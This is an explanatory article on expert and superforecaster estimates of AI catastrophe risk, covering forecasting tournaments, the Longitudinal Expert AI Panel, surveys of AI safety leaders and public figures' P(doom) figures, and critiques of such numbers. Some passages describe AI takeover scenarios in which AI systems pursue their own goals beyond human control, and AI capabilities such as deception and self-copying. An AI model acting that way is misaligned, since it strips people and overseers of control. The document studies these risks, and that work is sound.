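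Some popular topics of debate hardly mattered to the forecasts. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, or if the US government required tests before companies deployed AI. The groups disagreed strongly about explosive growth by 2070, and participants also disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely and four neither. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

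Near-term expectations therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement, as far as these questions can show. Several answers together might explain more, but the organisers asked each question separately. The scores for each question can't simply be added up, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

### Different worldviews

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagreed about how to predict the future. The sceptics generally started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about it tend to fail. The worried participants started from what happened to other animals, such as the large mammals on most continents, when a more intelligent species arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out, while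 the worried participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

The two groups also trusted different people. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, each group would have learned most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The median worried participant would have learned a lot from alignment researchers becoming less worried, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind mainly as a sign that new evidence had appeared. If so, each group doubted that the other's experts would respond sensibly to evidence.

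This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it has had the least testing. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a preference for long arguments is a worldview only if the worried group has it on other subjects too, and that otherwise it might be special pleading about AI. Another suggested that the preference comes from the position the worried group was defending, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with history has to explain each step. A third replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. Repeating the experiment on a different subject would help settle this, and Rosenberg and colleagues list it among their ideas for further research.

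### How much 22 people can show

The organisers chose participants for their extreme views, so 0.12% and 20% are not estimates of what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. The selection also explains part of the gap between the two figures. People with intermediate views might have moved more, or found different cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much their rankings depended on who took part, only a few of the top questions clearly stood out.

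The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk given a "yes" was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a fuller version, it was 17%, so an event that had seemed a reason for more worry now seemed a reason for less. People may not know in advance what would change their minds. These participants had also said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

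One question from the list appears to have been settled already. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the mathematician David Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, a proof made with AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics had given a "yes" a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. Under the question's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides whether AI supplied the key pieces. If the panel decides that it did, the sceptics will have been closer, unlike on the tournament's questions about AI progress. But neither group thought a "yes" would change the risk much. Given a "yes", the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%.

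A "no" to the METR question would do more to narrow the gap, but that answer can't come before the end of 2030.

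## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The studies described so far mostly recorded a group's views only once. When a later survey gives different numbers, it can be hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people answered. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people about once a month and should run for at least three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

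### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, so it invited four kinds of expert, not only AI researchers. Of the 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 were from policy organisations, 76 were computer scientists, 76 were from the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute found many of the computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers. Twelve of the 339 had appeared on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

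Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists completed a survey, half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Those who joined were more likely than those invited to have ties to effective altruism (28% versus 14%) and less likely to work at a leading AI company (8% versus 18%). Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for both differences, and their results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences nobody recorded, such as how worried people already were about AI.

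The panellists take more time than most survey respondents. Each early survey had five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes answering them, while the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

The first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had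 happened, not how likely the scenario was.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem in November 2025, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the panellist should give the average share they expect, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. Another panellist who gives rapid progress no chance, but expects 23% of the others to choose "rapid" anyway, should answer 23%.

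Nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. If most respondents gave their own probability instead, the original report may have been roughly right by accident.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended asking about votes. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of the scenario itself would be hard to score, while anyone can count votes. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error left most of the report's 18 questions unaffected, but thought it affected the one people most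 wanted answered, and suggested asking for a plain probability alongside the question about votes.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The correction doesn't address this. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and the ambitious starting point may have made the faster scenarios seem more plausible.

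### The forecast for AGI

In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This test is demanding, but a system could pass it without controlling a robot or being far better than the best humans.

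The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't come this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
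|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is around a third by 2046 and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. That 50% date is about ten years later than the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even though AI Impacts' respondents had to include physical work and two and a half years of rapid AI progress had passed between the surveys. The difference may come from the wording or from who answered, since most of the panel's experts are not AI researchers.

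As with the question about scenarios, panellists were predicting a vote, this time by estimating the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This avoids the worst of the earlier confusion, because a probability is the right kind of answer to a yes-or-no question, but the chance of that vote can still differ from the chance of AGI. Experts could argue for years about whether a system meets the definition in "every" occupation, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2045 might reasonably answer 2050. A panellist might also give an earlier date if they expect an excited panel to declare AGI too soon. The effect on the 80% is probably small, because the panel would have decades to decide, but the dates could be several years off in either direction.

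Summaries also tend to omit the vote. The institute's headline for this result is that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100. Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, complained about a different summary, the institute's blog post on when AI would beat superforecasters. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the post left out important detail from the full report.

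The eighth survey was the first to repeat an earlier question. Panellists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed. The changes were modest, with about three-quarters of participants staying within one point of their first answer and 11% lowering their forecast by more than a point.

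The superforecasters now expect about as much of AI as the experts do. In the 2022 tournament they expected much less of AI than the experts did, and in the panel's first surveys they still expected slightly less. By the spring of 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

### The risk if progress is slow or rapid

In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked panellists about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. For catastrophes caused by AI, panellists gave separate probabilities depending on whether AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. By then the institute described the rapid scenario as one where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The conditional figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and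 the unconditional ones from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Unlike a single P(doom), these figures separate timelines from conditional risk. Suppose two people both accept the 2% and the 10% by 2100, but one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely. Ignoring the moderate scenario for simplicity, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 8.4%, and the whole difference comes from their timelines. Whatever they believe about the speed of progress to 2030, their estimates must stay between 2% and 10%. Someone who puts the risk of this event at 0.1% or 30% must therefore disagree with the median expert about the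 risk in at least one of the scenarios.

The design also commits panellists to revising their estimates as AI develops. If AI in 2030 looks like the rapid scenario, a panellist who gave the median answers should raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 5% to around 10%.

The 2% estimate for slow progress includes some risk from AI that arrives later, because slow progress to 2030 could be followed by rapid progress in the 2030s. A world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries, so speed may not explain the whole five-fold increase. Combining the conditional figures into an overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the flawed 2025 question failed to measure.

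Panellists on both sides thought faster progress was riskier because it would leave less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill as much as 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

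The panel's estimates are lower than those from the 2022 tournament. For a catastrophe of the same size, the tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100, compared with the panel's 5%, or slightly under 12% if AI progress is rapid. The drop more likely comes from a change in how the institute chose experts than from more reassuring evidence, since AI progressed quickly over those four years. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, while only 12% of the panel's experts, after weighting, had any tie to the movement.

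The tenth survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, used the same scenarios to ask about AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Even if AI can do nearly everything as well as the best humans by 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades. The worried participants in the 2023 experiment thought it nearly as likely as not that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. Even when told to assume very capable AI, the panel's experts seem to imagine a much less disrupted world than those participants did, which helps explain their moderate estimates of risk.

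In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to four leading AI models. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times those of the human experts. In July an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, so this result doesn't show that AI models are better than people at predicting unprecedented disasters later this century.

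### How the threshold changes the answer

In the ninth survey, the median expert also gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave it 70% and the public 35%. The experts' unconditional estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same date was 2%.

Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people, whereas 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Someone can think such an event is likely without worrying about losing control of AI, so a headline about a "major AI-driven harm event" is weak evidence about P(doom).

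A study with a threshold between these two produced the most alarming figures for the next few years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each person rating only those within their expertise. Assuming organisations and governments took no further steps to reduce the risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, designing weapons or copying itself. Assuming practical, affordable precautions, the estimate for that risk fell to 12%, but none of the 24 was below 5%.

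The 21.5% is about 70 times the panel's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030. Much of that gap must come from the Delphi study's definition of "catastrophic" harm, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as privacy or democracy. The financial threshold is low compared with the others. In the panel's ninth survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. "Catastrophic" is also the top level of the study's scale and includes everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% is for extinction.

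The threshold can't explain everything, though. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI failures of any kind would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that year. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single category, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The intangible harms may account for some of this difference. The Delphi figures are also means, while the panel's are medians, and people who specialise in a risk may be more worried about it than others.

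Adding the 24 risks together would be wrong because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped terrorists build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated and that they didn't ask for the chance of at least one. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the 24 risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

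### Uncertainty and disagreement

Panellists often gave a range as well as a central estimate. They named a low value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too high, and a high value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too low. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. The variation in the pooled forecast then splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within each forecast}+\text{variance between forecasters' means}$$

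Across the questions of this kind in the first three surveys, 49% of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, experts forecast the share of American working hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030. The middle half of their central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical range an individual expert gave was almost as wide, from 9% to 28%.

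This split shows that many experts who disagree about AI's near future are far from sure of their own views. It doesn't apply directly to P(doom), because it comes from questions about quantities such as working hours, electricity use and test scores, and people who give a single probability of catastrophe don't usually state a range around it.

The experts also disagreed widely on questions that asked for a single probability. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Profession explained little of the disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts on average. Panellists also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One thought nothing since ChatGPT's release justified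 expecting rapid progress by 2030, while another called the progress over that period "qualitatively immense".

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimates of extinction risk remained much higher than the superforecasters' even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

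### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious. In the fourth survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to reach 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

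The eighth survey asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

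Early results like these can make forecasters look more cautious than they are. If someone predicts that AI will pass a test in 2030, we can learn in 2026 that the prediction was too late, but we can't learn that it was too early until 2030. We can't judge the panel fairly until the deadlines for its questions have passed. Still, the 2022 tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on questions that have now resolved. Both results are good reasons to suspect that the panel's date for AGI is too late. If so, its estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid is a better guide to what the median expert believes about the world we are in than its unconditional estimate of 5%.

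## Estimates from AI safety specialists and public figures

The expert panel's organisers checked that people with ties to effective altruism weren't distorting its results. A February 2026 survey covered people with far closer ties to the movement, the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published.

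The respondents' median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer when AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years.

The summit's question didn't require AI to be the cause. One respondent thought extinction was hard to bring about, and most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence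 on it, even if no humans like today's remained.

The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median 50% year was 2033, and the answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. Even the latest is earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050, although the summit's definition included physical jobs and the panel's didn't. (The panel's test was stricter about non-physical work.)

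The 18-year range understates these people's uncertainty, because each answer is only the middle of someone's forecast. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195.

### Who gets invited

The organisers warned that most respondents had probably gone into this work because they already thought the risks deserved attention. In the comments, titotal, the blogger who had criticised the panel's question about votes, added that the same selection effect applies to timelines, since someone who expects AGI to be very far away has little reason to become an AI safety leader. People who worry about the harms AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

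Another commenter complained of an echo chamber, saying that the organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, have them read memos by the most prominent among them, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. A third commenter thought the sample was too broad, because only a few people shape the ideas of each school of thought and an average across a large meeting hides what those few believe.

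Estimates can vary widely even within AI safety. In 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares's organisation, surveyed 44 people at AI safety groups and AI companies on how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among the five who said they worked at MIRI, and 26% among those at OpenAI.

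The second survey had 75 respondents from a wider range of organisations and asked about existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause, including misuse. Its question was broader, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was only 10%. The inclusion of MIRI staff in the first survey doesn't explain most of that gap, because its median was still 26% after excluding them and the people who named no employer. The second survey also had respondents choose from a list of percentages, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. The list may have made low answers seem normal, but nobody tested this.

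### What named people have said

Lists of famous people's P(doom) figures often leave out the event, the deadline and the date. Axios reports Elon Musk's figure as around 20%, while *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) includes a table that lists it as 10–30%. The same table lists over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and "more than 0%" for OpenAI's Sam Altman. Yudkowsky's figure is especially hard to interpret without its conditions. The title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, and someone who accepted it could still have a low P(doom) if they expected the world to ban superintelligence.

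Other estimates are easier to trace to something the person said or wrote:

| Person | Date | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | 10 years | 35% |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | One in three |
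| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025 | AI takes over | None given | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | "Doom" | None given | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his figure to Axios. It is unclear whether an outcome must involve deaths to count as going "really, really badly". Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, spoke at a summit in New Delhi and added that the outcome "depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

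Hinton's 10–20% has become attached to several events. In the 2025 interview, which Fortune reported, he was talking about AI taking over, and he called the figure a "wild guess". When a presenter on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) described it in August 2026 as the chance that AI "will wipe out humanity", Hinton neither confirmed nor corrected this, and said again that such numbers were guesses. Axios then cited the broadcast as the source of a recent estimate by Hinton. On another occasion he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

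Hinton also told CNN that he had become a little less scared over the past year because of the idea that people might build AI systems that care more about humans than about themselves. By November he was saying that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report from that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

Christiano, who gave those lectures, has made the most alarming short-range estimates. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his estimate of about a 50% chance of takeover within three years. The estimate assumes that nobody slows AI development down, though Christiano hopes governments will.

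A week later Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence over the same period, assuming companies don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that the risk of takeover within the year would be very roughly 30% if superintelligence arrived in that time. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

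His view carries some extra weight because it has changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. One reason he gave for his alarm was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are strong evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent system would try to take over.

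Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has warned in words rather than numbers, as in CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks any figure is a wild guess. His comparison with nuclear war gives an upper limit only to someone who already has an estimate of the probability of nuclear war. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says fears of extinction are wrong, and also "extremely destructive" because they harm teenagers' mental health.

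Bates calculates a low estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to the Future Fund's essay contest, with a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates argues that averages mislead when each step in a calculation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%. The average is about 10%, but there is a two-in-three chance that the risk is 1% or less. Bates similarly concludes that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. This is a useful way to describe uncertainty, but the person in the example would still need the 10% average to place a bet, because it includes the one-in-three chance that the risk is 30%.

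### From takeover to extinction

Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, gave his 35% in the comments on the summit survey. He said he mostly agreed with Redwood's estimate, by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, of a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over. Together these give

$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09$$

or about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in the next ten years. Since Greenblatt also expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average, a person who would otherwise live through the period has about a 17% chance of dying because of one. The same beliefs can therefore produce a headline figure of 35%, 17% or 9%.

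Shlegeris's 35% is an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, while Hubinger's "over 10%" refers to the death of all humans, so the two are closer than they look. Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover would cause human extinction at 25%. That would make Shlegeris's chance of extinction about 9%, and Hubinger's chance of takeover at least 40%. The comparison is slightly inexact because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years.

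### September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. By 10 September the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Nairobi Law Monthly reported that Hubinger was worried about future systems that might improve themselves and called the risk from existing models "low".

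Some readers conflated the posts. Shendruk combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, to get a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. Coxon gave no probability, and Hubinger's deadline was ten years away, in 2036. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over those ten years, the figure for 2030 would be about 4%.

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Critics said AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. After months of talking to dozens of employees, Axios thought the fear was real. Resigning in protest or admitting that your employer has no plan would also be unlikely to help sell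 shares. But sincere people can be wrong, so this is better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of how great the danger is.

It isn't clear whether people exaggerate or play down their estimates in public. Coxon said executives choose calmer words for the press than they use in private. A participant in an earlier survey of AI safety researchers recalled feeling uneasy about putting outcomes at 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10%, even though the survey was probably anonymous. But among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) may be a way to show commitment. The same person could feel pressure to give a lower estimate to one audience and a higher one to another.

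The posts also reached people who aren't used to this way of speaking. People at AI companies may use 10% as shorthand for being very uncertain, but outsiders hear it as they would a safety warning about an aeroplane. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

### The objection that the numbers have no basis

Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging many such hunches just turns baseless numbers into a single baseless number, and that the attention they get distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as scams that use faked videos.

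Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most detailed version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that governments shouldn't impose burdens on people because of estimates that nobody can justify. They examine three ways to justify an estimate.

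Insurers estimate risk from past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. The comparisons people suggest, such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of other animals, give no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* argues that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to the AI we have now.

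Nobody has a theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop that is reliable enough to make up for the lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but scientists can estimate that risk using thousands of smaller impacts and the physics of large ones.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting an event so unlike an election. They add that ordinary scores can't identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Showing that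 the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score.

This is a good reason not to rely on track records to choose between 1% and one in a million, but it matters less for most of the estimates in the table. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of fifty unrelated events whose true probability is 1%, they should expect about ten to happen. Probably one or none will, and the error will be obvious. For estimates of 10% or more, the stronger objection to using track records is that skill at predicting other things may not carry over to predicting AI extinction.

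Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. They suspect selection effects among forecasters as well as AI researchers, because people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts a 0% chance of something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess too high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

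Even a well-founded estimate might not help policymakers much, because people can disagree about whether a given probability is low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Why people estimate anyway

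Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that the alternative to numbers is vaguer language. When Narayanan and Kapoor say some policies would help even if the risk is "negligible", readers can't tell whether that means 1% or one in a million. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also sees value in watching how estimates change. On 15 December 2021, the site's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, they had raised it to 70%, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This shows that forecasts can be useful without many similar past cases, though wars between neighbours are much more familiar than AI takeovers.

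Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to find, as one of Hickman's own examples unintentionally shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

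Decisions also imply estimates. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth the money only if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure on cost is acting as if the chance is lower, even if it refuses to name a figure. It has to judge whether the chance is more plausibly above or below 1%, but it doesn't need a precise P(doom). In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for AI extinction by 2100 were on opposite sides of 1%.

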